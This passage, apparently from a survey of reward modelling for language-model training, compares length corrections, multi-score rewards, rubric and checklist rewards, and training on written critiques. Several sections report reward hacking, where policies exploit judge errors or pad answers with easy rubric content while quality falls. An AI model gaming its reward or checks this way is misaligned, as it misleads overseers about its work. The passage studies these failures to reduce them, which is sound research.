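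They tested this in a simulation like the one Gao's team used, with a 7-billion-parameter reward model standing in for the human raters. With an ordinary reward model trained on the stand-in's labels, over-optimisation eventually set in, as it had for Gao's team. With InfoRM, the scores from both the stand-in and the trained reward model kept rising, even when the researchers had reversed 25% of the labels.

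A bottleneck should discard random reversals, because nothing in the answers predicts them. Length is harder to remove because it often does predict the labels. In the earlier set of 100 comparisons, length alone predicted the label in 79, so a bottleneck would probably keep it. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025) make this objection to InfoRM in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* and propose DIR, a method that removes only features that the developer names.

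DIR trains a small second network to predict which of two answers is longer from the reward model's internal representation of them. The reward model learns to predict the annotators' choices while making the longer answer harder for the second network to identify. Unlike a linear penalty, this can remove both simple and complicated traces of length.

Li and colleagues used PPO to train two starting models with different rewards and averaged their accuracy over nine benchmarks.

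| | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | OpenRLHF-Llama3-8B-SFT |
|---|---|---|
| Before PPO | 62.8% | 55.7% |
| Public Skywork reward model | 63.3% | 56.9% |
| Length penalty | 61.4% | 56.5% |
| InfoRM | 62.8% | 55.3% |
| DIR | 66.2% | 59.3% |

DIR had the highest average for both models. When another language model judged the answers, the Llama policy trained with DIR beat its starting model 54.3% of the time and used 679 tokens on average instead of 754. But about three-quarters of Llama's gain in accuracy came from TriviaQA, where most of the other rewards also produced large gains. The correlation between length and reward fell only from 0.53 to 0.47, so removing length bias may not explain the improvement. Lamparth and colleagues left DIR among their 13 undetermined cases for a similar reason.

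Here the plain length penalty lowered Llama's MMLU accuracy from 72% to 65% and raised its TriviaQA accuracy from 33% to 47%, the reverse of the pattern in the smaller Llama model. Which ability a length penalty damages seems to depend on the model and the training set-up.

The clearest case for discarding information comes from an experiment on bold text. Li and colleagues added pairs of answers with identical wording to the training data and labelled the bold version as better. These pairs made up 0.7% of the data, but an ordinary reward model trained on it preferred bold text 89% of the time. With DIR the figure was 51%, close to the ideal of 50%, since bold type carried no information about quality in the added pairs. DIR also improved accuracy on difficult chat, safety and reasoning comparisons, but accuracy on ordinary chat comparisons fell from 98% to 93%.

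They tested sycophancy in a similarly artificial way, by adding "Yes, you are right" to some answers, more often to preferred ones. When the phrase later appeared only in the worse answers, an ordinary reward model chose the better answer 82.6% of the time, InfoRM 87.2% and DIR 88.6%. DIR's accuracy fell to 84.4% when it also corrected for length, so the two corrections partly interfered with each other. Correcting for a stock phrase is also much easier than recognising an answer that endorses a user's false belief in its own words.

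Losing information can help when the lost feature is spurious, as bold type was here, but length is often partly useful. Lamparth and colleagues cite a study in which two length corrections lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the errors on prompts where annotators wanted the longer answer. In the same study, a reward model that scored length separately and learned how much it should count for each prompt worked better. A language model judge rated the resulting policy's answers better than those from ordinary training 37% of the time and worse 28% of the time, although they were shorter on average.

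## Does splitting the judgement into several scores help?

Separate scores for aspects of an answer, such as its accuracy, completeness, tone and length, keep more of an annotator's judgement than a choice of "A over B" does. They also let a developer decide how much each aspect should count. But training still needs a single number for each answer, or for each part of it, so someone has to combine the scores.

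### Marking the errors in an answer

In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) had a small language model answer factual questions using passages supplied with each question, and had annotators mark the errors. The annotators marked irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent phrases, sentences with wrong or unsupported facts, and information missing from the answer as a whole.

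The researchers trained a reward model for each kind of error. The relevance model gave a reward after every phrase, the factual model after every sentence, and the completeness model at the end of the answer. They multiplied these rewards by 0.3, 0.5 and 0.3 respectively and trained the policy with PPO. If answer A came from this policy, the warning would earn a positive reward and the redundant last paragraph would earn a negative one, whereas the single judgement "A over B" rewards both.

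The same annotators also compared pairs of answers, and the researchers trained another policy on those preferences. On 200 test questions, annotators preferred the policy trained on separate rewards 61 times and the other policy 49 times, with ties on the rest. Chance could easily produce that gap. The evidence on completeness is stronger, with 39 wins for the policy trained on separate rewards and 19 losses. It also made fewer factual errors. Training on preferences made answers more irrelevant or repetitive than they were at the start, and training on separate rewards avoided this.

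These results don't show whether it helped more to separate the kinds of error or to locate them. Another experiment in the same study varied only how precisely the reward located errors. The researchers trained a model to be less toxic with a single automatic toxicity score, applied either to the whole text or after each sentence. Toxicity fell from 0.19 to 0.13 with the whole-text reward and to 0.08 with the sentence rewards.

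Separate rewards also let a developer change the trade-off between qualities without collecting new labels. When Wu and colleagues raised the weight on relevance from 0.3 to 0.4, answers became 24% shorter but less factual and less complete. When they removed the relevance reward, answers became 76% longer, because the policy copied large parts of the passages, which earned a high completeness reward.

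### Rating each quality

In *HelpSteer*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) argued that preference datasets don't record what makes one answer more helpful than another. They had annotators at a contractor rate 37,000 answers from 0 to 4 for helpfulness and four other qualities: correctness (all the relevant facts and no errors), coherence (clear and consistent writing), complexity (how much expertise the answer reflects) and verbosity (how much detail it contains). The other four ratings together explained 73% of the variation in the helpfulness ratings.

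In *HelpSteer2*, the follow-up dataset by Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), helpfulness correlated at 0.94 with correctness and only 0.06 with verbosity. This suggests that careful annotators value substance far more than length. But the same person rated both qualities, and Hosking's team found that an overall impression can affect how people judge specific qualities, so the 0.94 may overstate the link between helpfulness and correctness.

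The researchers trained a reward model to predict all five ratings and then combined three of them into one reward:

reward = 0.65 · helpfulness + 0.8 · correctness + 0.45 · coherence

They chose the weights that best separated good answers from bad ones on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. Suppose a careful annotator rates answer A 3, 4 and 3 on these qualities and answer B 1, 1 and 4. The weighted totals are 6.5 for A and 3.25 for B. But asking about correctness separately doesn't help if the annotator doesn't notice the error. An annotator who missed the absent warning might give B 4 for everything, for a total of 7.6, and B would win.

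*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) compared a reward model trained on all five ratings with one trained on helpfulness alone, using the same answers and starting model. The helpfulness-only model scored 93.0% on RewardBench and the five-rating model 92.4%. The difference is small, but there is no sign that the extra ratings helped. A separate correctness rating adds little if correctness and helpfulness nearly always go together.

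A high weight on correctness doesn't guarantee a more truthful policy. When Wang and colleagues trained a policy with PPO on the combined HelpSteer2 reward, its score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell from 0.60 to 0.56. They suspect the training prompts contained too few multiple-choice questions like those in the test.

### How a rubric becomes a reward

HelpSteer scored every answer on the same five qualities. A rubric can include criteria specific to one question, such as whether the answer warns that two medicines interact. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on rubrics for about 20,000 medical questions, and another on rubrics for about 20,000 science questions.

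Their method has three steps. First, a language model reads the question and a reference answer and writes a list of criteria, each labelled essential, important, optional or pitfall (a mistake to avoid). Next, a second language model, the judge, reads the policy's answer and marks each criterion 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if it doesn't. Finally, a formula combines the marks:

reward = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + …) / (w₁ + w₂ + …)

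Here c₁ is the mark for the first criterion and w₁ is its weight. The researchers set the weights by hand at 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for pitfalls. In a second version, the judge read the whole rubric and gave the answer one rating from 1 to 10. This version worked best overall, so most of the benefit may come from showing the judge the criteria rather than from adding up the marks.

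The table shows results on HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations, for models trained on 3,500 of its prompts and tested on 1,000 others. The rubric rows use the overall rating.

| What the judge had when rating answers | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Only the question and answer | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
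| A rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |
| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

A reference answer or a rubric alone added about 8 points, and a rubric written from a reference answer added 12. However, HealthBench also scores answers with rubrics, and the researchers used the same judge, GPT-4o-mini, for training and testing. A policy that had learned to exploit the judge's mistakes would have scored well on the test too. This objection applies less to their result on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, where the best rubric method beat the direct 1-to-10 rating by up to 7% in relative terms.

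Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, applied a similar method to 130,000 everyday requests. A language model looked at several attempts at each request, listed the ways an answer could fail, and gave each item on the list a weight from 0 to 100. A judge then scored two new answers on every item, with help from small programs for items such as whether a word appears. The researchers averaged the scores, labelled the higher-scoring answer as preferred, and trained with DPO. This reduced the detailed scores to "A over B", although the comparison reflected criteria written for that request.

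The study compared checklist scoring with a leading reward model from Skywork and with the same judge working without a checklist. InFoBench and FollowBench test whether a model follows detailed instructions, while Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval test general helpfulness.

| | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
| Skywork reward model | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
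| Judge without a checklist | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
| Judge with a checklist | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 36.2 |

The checklist clearly helped the judge, since the judge and the training method were otherwise almost the same. But the paper's title is too strong, because the ordinary reward model did better on both tests of general helpfulness. It still led on AlpacaEval, by 41.5 to 37.1, after the scores were adjusted for length. Checklists seem most useful when the request itself contains a list of requirements.

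Later work has reproduced the gains on benchmarks. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports that standard rubric training raised a 4-billion-parameter model's average score on seven benchmarks from 39.2 to 45.6. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) cites work in which using automatic checks to reward answers to closed questions and rubrics for open ones did better than using either alone.

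### How the dangerous answer can win

Here are the two medicines answers, scored on four criteria with the weights from *Rubrics as Rewards*.

| Criterion | Label | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warns of the interaction | Essential | 1.0 | 1 | 0 |
| Avoids redundant material | Pitfall | 0.9 | 0 | 1 |
| Has a clear layout | Optional | 0.3 | 0 | 1 |
| Has a friendly tone | Optional | 0.3 | 0 | 1 |
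| Reward | | | 0.40 | 0.60 |

B wins, although the warning has the highest weight. With β at 0.1, the ideal policy would multiply the ratio of B to A by 7.4. The judge recorded that B lacks the warning, but the total doesn't show it. A would win if the warning's weight were above 1.5. If the developer then added two more optional criteria that only B meets, the weight would have to exceed 2.1 for A to win, so a weight that works for one rubric can fail for a longer one.

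The published rubrics have the same weakness. One by Gunjal and colleagues is for a question about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient. An answer that met every criterion except the one about the recommended dose would still earn 81% of the reward.

The result changes if the developer makes the warning a veto by multiplying the total by the mark for the warning. A still scores 0.40, but B now scores 0, so the ideal policy multiplies the ratio of A to B by 55. B would score 1 if it included the warning, so training still rewards better layout and tone.

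A minimum threshold does the same job when the judge gives marks out of 10. If B told the user to "ask a pharmacist about other medicines", the judge might give it 4 for the warning. A threshold of 6 would reject that answer and a threshold of 3 would accept it, so the developer still has to choose the threshold.

Vetoes can also slow learning. If the policy's answers rarely include the warning, every answer in most groups will score zero, and GRPO will get no training signal from those groups.

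*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives evidence that the problem occurs in practice. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on medical rubrics with the usual weighted sum. On HealthBench, they measured coverage (how well answers met each question's detailed criteria) and appropriateness (how well answers met criteria that physicians had agreed on, such as stating an emergency referral clearly). Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When told "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with almost 11,000 characters and failed both physician criteria for that case.

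The researchers also edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and measured how each edit changed the reward. The middle column puts the weighted sum's criteria into groups, and a group earns credit only if the answer meets all its criteria. ProRubric, the method they propose, rewrites the groups and adds a condition to each that cancels its credit, such as delaying urgent care.

| Edit | Weighted sum | Groups | ProRubric |
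|---|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without analysing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |

Paraphrasing an answer changed the rewards by about a point, and deleting the key advice changed the weighted-sum reward by no more than that. Naming an item raised the reward by much more.

Grouping weakens this incentive. If the policy meets each of three criteria in a group half the time, meeting the fourth completes the group only one time in eight. Grouping the original criteria recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, and having the judge score the whole list at once recovered nearly 40%. ProRubric raised appropriateness to 36.8 and coverage to 35.0.

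That is still far below the untrained model's 54.1 for appropriateness. Ordinary supervised training on example answers from the same dataset produced a model that scored above the untrained one on appropriateness and about the same as ProRubric on HealthBench coverage. But it reduced accuracy on medical exam questions from 65.2% to 59.5%, while ProRubric left that accuracy almost unchanged. A language model, not doctors, judged both coverage and appropriateness.

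The collapse doesn't happen on every kind of task. On writing tasks, two judges that saw no rubric almost always preferred the model trained with the weighted sum to the untrained one. On science questions, one judge preferred the untrained model about 1% of the time and the other about 90% of the time, so it is unclear whether training helped. A weighted sum seems most dangerous when one criterion matters far more than the rest.

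### Why answers grow longer under rubrics

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) separates two reasons why a rubric score can rise while answers get worse. The judge may give credit for criteria that the answer doesn't meet, in which case training has over-optimised an imperfect judge. The rubric may also omit something important, and that information is lost even if the judge is perfect.

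To study the judge's mistakes, researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model with either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as judge. They then compared each judge's decisions to mark new criteria as met with the verdicts of three leading models. With GPT-4o-mini on medical questions, the share of new credit that all three models rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

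Both judges made the same kinds of mistake. They gave full credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, treated an implied point as stated, or accepted a mention of the right topic in place of the specific claim. A judge like this might accept "some medicines don't mix well" as a warning about the two medicines, and that sentence would get past a veto.

Even with the stronger judge, the medical answers got worse overall. Models judging with the rubric preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts, but without the rubric the same models preferred the original policy on 78.4%.

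| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Overall quality | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Average answer length rose from 2,086 to 5,778 characters, probably because the rubrics mainly rewarded answers for what they included. Criteria that reward the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a clear style, made up 90.2% of the weight, while criteria about avoiding errors or unwanted content made up only 8.6%. It is easier to list what an answer should include than all the ways it could mislead or bore the reader.

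Training improved the policy most on the content that was easiest to add. The share of safety-disclaimer criteria that the policy met rose from 26% to 60%, because advice to see a doctor fits almost any medical question. Specific facts each fit only a few questions, and the share of criteria met for them rose only from 21% to 34%, although they carried almost half of the total weight.

Longer answers contained more wrong claims mainly because they made more claims. When the policy met more of the presence criteria on a given prompt, its answers tended to contain more wrong claims, but the proportion of claims that were wrong hardly changed. Mahmoud and colleagues stress that these are correlations, and they trained each version only once. Length may also be a symptom of the problem, since shortening the trained model's answers by 42% in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* didn't restore their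 appropriateness.

HealthBench's physician-written rubrics give 22.5% of their weight to avoiding faults. On that benchmark, the same trained policy's answers grew less, from 2,067 to 3,444 characters, and overall quality fell only from 4.64 to 4.41. The policy wasn't trained on those rubrics, so this doesn't show that a better balance of criteria would prevent the problem.

Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, tested a direct remedy. They point out that a standard rubric measures recall, the share of the desired content that an answer includes, but not precision, the share of the answer that is worth including. Their reward, FORK, splits an answer into sentences and counts a sentence towards precision only if it is factually correct and contributes enough to the rubric. Several sentences that address the same criterion share its credit, so repetition doesn't pay. With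 equal weight on both measures, the reward is

2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

A long answer with a recall of 0.9 and a precision of 0.2 scores 0.33. A shorter one with 0.7 for both scores 0.7.

On medical questions, FORK's answers covered about as much of the rubric as the standard policy's and were less than half as long. When GPT-5.4 judged without a rubric, it preferred the standard policy's answers to the original model's 10.6% of the time, and FORK's answers to the original model's 68.0% of the time. On HealthBench, the figures were 22.1% and 74.1%. This is the best evidence so far that the form of the reward caused much of the damage, although the judge was a language model, not patients or doctors.

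### Unlisted qualities, weights and cost

FORK makes it more important that the rubric is complete, because a sentence that addresses no criterion lowers precision even if it is true and useful. If the rubric for the medicines question doesn't mention alcohol, a correct warning about drinking would count against the answer. Ryu and colleagues found that the language models they considered as judges agreed only moderately with stronger models about which sentences were necessary.

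Adding a general criterion can cover some omissions. In early experiments by Viswanathan and colleagues, policies sometimes wrote an overview of an answer instead of the answer, so the researchers added to every checklist a requirement that answers address the request directly and without excessive information. *MetaRubric* (2026) describes a way to adapt the rubric during training in response to the policy's answers. Both approaches depend on a person or model recognising the fault. A new criterion can also shift training towards another fault, as happened with the length penalty. The framework of Lamparth and colleagues covers rubric rewards too.

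The weights are a judgement about what matters, but annotators rarely set them. Wu's team picked theirs, NVIDIA's researchers tuned theirs to a benchmark, and Viswanathan's team had a language model assign them. In a test by Gunjal and colleagues, removing the criteria's importance labels raised the HealthBench score slightly, from 37.2% to 38.8%. Removing the pitfall criteria made no difference, perhaps because language models find it hard to predict which mistakes a policy will make. An average over many questions could still hide the rare case in which one criterion should have decided the result.

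More detailed labels don't always take more work to collect. Annotators in the study by Wu and colleagues needed about six minutes per question, whether they marked errors in one answer or compared four answers in pairs. Reliable ratings take more work. For HelpSteer2, NVIDIA used about 1,000 annotators, collected at least three sets of ratings for each answer and discarded about half of the annotations.

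When language models write the rubrics and grade answers against them, computing replaces most of this labour. Viswanathan's team needed about four days on eight high-end graphics processors to grade their answers, because the judge scored every item 25 times. Scoring each item five times would have cut the time by more than half, but the gains on difficult instructions would have been less consistent. A stronger judge makes fewer mistakes for the policy to exploit, but developers still use weak judges, partly because strong ones are more expensive to run. GPT-OSS-120B, for example, is much more expensive than GPT-4o-mini.

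## Does training on written feedback work better?

The annotator in the medicines example could have written, "A warns that the two medicines interact. B reads better but leaves that out. A's last paragraph is redundant." This comment includes most of what the row "A over B" leaves out. A developer can use it to train a reward model, to have the policy revise its answer and then imitate the revision, or to adjust the policy's probabilities directly. If the comment is only used to train a reward model, the policy still learns from one number per answer, so the comment can help only by improving that number.

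### Training the reward model on critiques

Ye and Benton (2026) made the fullest comparison of written feedback with scores, in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to write short stories, and Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, to plan experiments in AI safety research. Claude Opus, a stronger model standing in for a human expert whose time is scarce, read each story or plan, wrote a long critique and gave a score from 0 to 100.

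The researchers first measured how much training could achieve if the expert's time were unlimited. They trained each policy on the expert's scores alone, using on the order of 100,000 scored answers. The expert's average score rose by 39 points for stories and 18 for plans. Further training made the policies' answers too similar to one another, so the researchers stopped there and treated these gains as the maximum for every method. Because scores alone had set that maximum, written feedback could improve on them only by needing less of the expert's time.

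To save that time, they used a copy of the policy's starting model as the reward model and taught it the expert's taste. In one version, they put a rubric based on the expert's critiques into the reward model's prompt. In another, they fine-tuned the reward model to write the expert's critique and then the score. At intervals during training, the expert critiqued a fresh batch of the policy's answers, and the reward model learned from those critiques too. The table shows how much of the maximum gain each version recovered.

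| How the reward model learned from the expert | Stories | Plans |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 8% | 39% |
| Rubrics in its prompt | 35% | 35% |
| Fine-tuning on fewer critiques | about 80% | 100% |
| Fine-tuning on more critiques | 100% | 100% |

For stories, recovering the full gain took about a third as many expert samples as training on the expert's scores, and the 80% result took as little as a twentieth as many. For plans, recovering the full gain took a tenth as many. Critiques of the policy's newer stories were important. When the researchers restarted the story training from scratch, a reward model trained only on critiques of the untrained policy's stories couldn't recover the full gain, but reward models from later rounds could.

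The reward model did as well when it learned from the expert's critiques alone as when it also had the scores. When it learned from the scores alone, the policy over-optimised it within 200 steps in every round, even though this reward model had as many expert samples as the one that recovered the full gain. Each new batch of scores restored the reward model's agreement with the expert, but the agreement quickly fell again.

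The critiques seem to have made the reward model much harder to exploit, but this last comparison changed two things at once. The reward model trained on scores produced only a number, while the others wrote an assessment before scoring, which might have made them more robust regardless of what they had learned from. The researchers made this comparison only for stories and ran each method only once or twice. A language model's critique may also be easier for another language model to learn from than a tired annotator's note.

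*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) came closer to isolating the effect of written feedback. Its reward models all write a critique before choosing between two answers, and they learn from critiques that people wrote. Developers usually reward such a model when its choice matches the annotator's, but with only two options it can easily be right for the wrong reason. In one example, a reward model judged two answers about the French Revolution equally accurate and picked the better-structured one. The annotator had picked the same answer because the other contained historical errors.

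Gemini 2.5 Pro, a leading Google model at the time, gave a flawed critique with 26% of its correct choices. A specialised reward model with 7 billion parameters did so with 44%.

The researchers, who work at Alibaba, therefore added a bonus for giving the annotator's reasons:

- 0 for a wrong choice;
- 1 for a right choice;
- 1 + λ for a right choice if the critique's main points match the annotator's closely enough.

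Another language model, GPT-5-mini, compares the main points. On 49 cases labelled by the researchers, it judged critiques correctly 86% of the time when it could compare them with the annotator's and 49% when it could not. Annotators had written critiques for only part of the data, so the researchers trained a separate model to predict the bonus for the rest.

Across seven tests, the bonus raised the average accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter reward model from 61.6% to 63.4%. (The paper gives the second figure as 64.8%, but its seven scores average 63.4%.) The gain is small, but it carried over to training. In comparisons judged by language models, the policy trained with the bonus won 52% of the time and lost 39% of the time, and its answers were shorter.

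With the bonus, the reward model's critiques also used words such as "incorrect" and "unusable" more often, while a model trained only on choices used "clear" and "comprehensive" more. Rewarding the annotators' reasons seems to have shifted the critiques from presentation towards substance.

Ordinary reward models, which output only a number, were more accurate than the critique-trained model at small sizes. Three ordinary models with 8 billion parameters had average accuracies between 65.7% and 68.7%, compared with 63.4% for the critique-trained model at 7 billion. At 32 billion parameters, the critique-trained model reached 73.0%, while an ordinary model with 70 billion reached only 71.8%. These figures only suggest that critique-writing models gain more from size, because different companies trained the ordinary models on different data.

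Training a reward model on human explanations can also make it worse. For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA asked annotators to explain in writing why they preferred one answer to another. They trained a 70-billion-parameter model to reproduce an explanation and then name the better answer, and compared it with other reward models trained on the same pairs of answers.

| What the reward model learned to produce | RewardBench score |
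|---|---|
| One justification per pair, followed by a choice | 86.1% |
| Up to three justifications per pair, each followed by a choice | 88.1% |
| The choice alone | 90.0% |
| A number, with the usual Bradley-Terry formula | 91.5% |

The best model that output a number used both ratings and the strength of preferences, and reached 94.1%. With up to three justifications per pair, most of the drop in performance was on maths and coding questions. On difficult chat comparisons, this version scored 82.2%, slightly better than the 80.0% from learning the choice alone. Learning a single justification did much worse, at 71.7%.

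A model trained to reproduce a justification has to learn its exact wording, but the reward bonus in the Alibaba study only required a model to make the annotator's main points in its own words. This difference may explain why human explanations helped in one study and hurt in the other, though the models, data and tests also differed.

### Imitating revised answers

Written feedback can also produce answers that no annotator was offered, such as B with the warning added. If the annotator writes "add that these two medicines interact", the policy can use this comment to revise its old answer. The developer then trains the policy to give the revised answer from the question alone.

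Jérémy Scheurer and colleagues trained language models in this way in 2022, as Ye and Benton note, and published further work on it in 2023. In the simple form of the method, the developer trains the policy to imitate only the revisions that are better than the original answers. This discards the failed revisions, which also contain information.

Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, made use of both. Their policy, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, answers a question, reads a critique and answers again. Training then makes the second answer more or less probable as a reply to the original question, according to

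advantage = reward of the second answer − average reward of the first answers

Suppose two of the policy's eight first attempts are correct, so their average reward is 0.25, and the critiques then help it get all eight second attempts right. Subtracting the average of the first attempts gives each second attempt an advantage of 0.75, so the policy learns from all of them. If the developer subtracted the average of the second attempts, every advantage would be zero and the policy would learn nothing from them.

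In a second method, the policy also learns to predict the critique of its own answer. The table compares both methods with GRPO, which used only the reward. All scores are for first attempts, made without feedback.

| | GRPO | Learning from revisions | Predicting critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (logic puzzles) | 37.3% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| MATH500 (maths problems) | 52.6% | 54.8% | 56.7% |
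| LitBench (stories, out of 10) | 6.8 | 8.8 | 8.4 |
| WritingBench (varied writing, out of 10) | 5.9 | 6.7 | 6.4 |

The gains were large on the puzzles and stories, and small in maths. To test whether the critiques' content mattered, the researchers replaced each one with a bare statement that the answer was correct or incorrect. Learning from revisions then worked less well on both puzzles and maths. Simply imitating successful revisions also worked less well than their method.

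However, the critic was a model with 235 billion parameters, about 30 times the size of the policy. Its critiques could identify a mistake in the reasoning or suggest a fix that the policy would not have found alone. A human expert could do the same, so this is an advantage of written feedback. But the puzzle and maths results show only that written feedback can teach a model how to solve problems, not that it reveals what people value in an answer.

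Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback*, tested a related method on tasks that depend more on judgement, such as playing a character, imitating a chatbot user or negotiating. A language model criticised each attempt by the policy, the policy tried again, and GRPO trained the policy on both attempts. The method averaged 0.726 over ten tasks, against 0.678 for GRPO with scores alone. It did better on eight of the tasks, but worse on playing literary characters and imitating pupils' mistakes in maths.

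In one social task, the characters have secrets to keep. Training on scores alone made the policy worse at keeping them, and training with critiques reduced this problem. The judge scored secrecy along with several other qualities, and a total can rise even when the secrecy score falls, whereas a critique can identify when the policy has revealed the secret.

### Feedback on every word

Self-distillation can also use a comment without asking for a new answer. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, give a simple example of their method, SDPO. A user asks for a Python function that returns all the numbers from 1 to n. The policy writes a function containing

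range(1, n + 1)

and receives the feedback "Don't include n." The policy now plays the part of a teacher. It reads the question and the feedback, goes through its original answer token by token, and calculates how probable each token would have been if it had known the feedback from the start. The advantage of a token is

log(probability with the feedback / probability without it)

Suppose that, after "n", the policy gives "+" a probability of 90% and a closing bracket 8% without the feedback, but 5% and 90% with it. The advantage of "+" is then log(0.05/0.90), or −2.9, and that of the bracket is log(0.90/0.08), or +2.4. The start of the function was right, so the feedback barely changes the probabilities of those tokens, and their advantages are close to zero. Training makes the bracket more probable after "n" and leaves the rest of the function almost unchanged. With a single pass-or-fail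 reward, GRPO would have made every token in the answer less probable.

A comment on answer A would work the same way. "The last paragraph is redundant" should make the policy less likely to start that paragraph, without affecting the warning. The policy has to interpret the comment correctly to change the right part of the answer.

The researchers tested SDPO with Qwen3-8B on LiveCodeBench v6, a set of 131 competition programming problems. The feedback consisted of error messages and failed tests, which are factual and contain no human opinions. Qwen3-8B solved 27.9% of the problems before training, 41.2% after training with GRPO, and 48.8% after training with SDPO. SDPO reached GRPO's final accuracy after a quarter as many attempts.

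Only part of this gain came from the error messages. The teacher also had access to another attempt at the same problem if one had succeeded, and the researchers tested the two kinds of help separately.

| What the teacher saw | Accuracy after 60 training steps |
|---|---|
| Error messages and failed tests | 39.9% |
| A successful attempt by the same policy | 42.6% |
| Both | 48.3% |

The two kinds of help therefore worked best together. A developer can find successful attempts with a pass-or-fail reward, so some of SDPO's benefit needs no written feedback. On science questions and tool use, where the teacher had only successful attempts to learn from, SDPO averaged about 70% and GRPO about 67%.

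The researchers also averaged SDPO's advantages over all the tokens in an answer, so that each answer again received one number. This version did worse than full SDPO but still beat GRPO. Part of the improvement therefore came from using a number based on more information, and part from dividing the credit among tokens.

Error messages have the clearest advantage over a pass-or-fail reward when every attempt fails. The reward is then the same each time and gives the policy nothing to learn from, but the error messages still differ. On nine very hard problems, SDPO found a solution within 2,750 attempts in 53% of runs, compared with 42% for repeated sampling from the untrained model.

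### How self-distillation fails

The teacher and the policy are the same model, so a mistake in one can spread to the other. When Hübotter and colleagues let the teacher change freely as the policy learned, training eventually broke down and accuracy never exceeded 36%. Holding the teacher close to its starting point raised the best accuracy to about 51%.

Self-distillation also depends on a model that can use feedback well. SDPO did much better than GRPO with larger Qwen3 models but only slightly better with small ones, and it did worse with Qwen2.5-1.5B, an older small model. A numeric reward can help a model that uses feedback poorly. Combining the two methods, with 90% of the weight on the advantage from the ordinary reward, improved results for the smallest Qwen3 model but did slightly worse than SDPO alone for larger models.

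A model can get worse at first even when it reads good feedback correctly. In *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger*, Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026) proved that SDPO's objective can lower a policy's reward even when the teacher is better than the policy. Suppose the policy can give an excellent answer worth 1, a mediocre one worth 0.5 or a bad one worth 0. After reading the feedback, the teacher strongly prefers the excellent answer.

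| | Excellent | Mediocre | Bad | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy before the update | 5% | 75% | 20% | 0.425 |
| Teacher | 75% | 5% | 20% | 0.775 |
| Policy after a small SDPO step | 7.8% | 68.3% | 23.9% | 0.420 |
| Policy after a small DistIL step | 12% | 68% | 20% | 0.460 |

In an idealised SDPO step, the new probability of each answer is proportional to

policy's probability × (teacher's probability / policy's probability)^η

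where η is the size of the step, 0.1 in the table. The mediocre answer loses a lot of probability, and the rest has to go somewhere. Excellent answers are still so rare that they can't absorb much of it, so bad answers gain some too, even though the teacher and the policy agreed about how often to give them. In this simple case, more steps towards the same teacher would eventually bring the policy up to the teacher's level. In real training, the teacher keeps changing.

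DistIL, Agrawal and colleagues' method, moves each probability a tenth of the way to the teacher's, so the average reward rises immediately. It also gives early tokens credit for what follows. SDPO compares the teacher and policy at each token separately, so it can miss an early choice that causes problems only later. The researchers prove that SDPO leaves the policy with a reward of 1/3 in a two-step example where 2/5 is possible.

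In experiments on four sciences with Qwen3-8B, DistIL averaged 76.1%, SDPO 73.0% and the better version of GRPO 71.1%. SDPO was less stable in long runs, and the share of biology questions it could solve in at least one of 16 attempts fell sharply after about 100 steps. It still averaged higher than GRPO, so the failure described in the proof is possible but not usual.

### Asking for an answer that deserves praise

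Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback without Scalar Rewards*, tried to do without rewards. They give the model a question and the feedback that an answer received, and train it to produce that answer. The model learns what sort of answer leads to "correct and clear" and what sort leads to "incoherent and incomplete". When someone then asks a question, the system adds a favourable comment to the prompt, and the model writes an answer that would deserve it. The researchers repeatedly ask for good answers, collect new feedback on them and train the model again.

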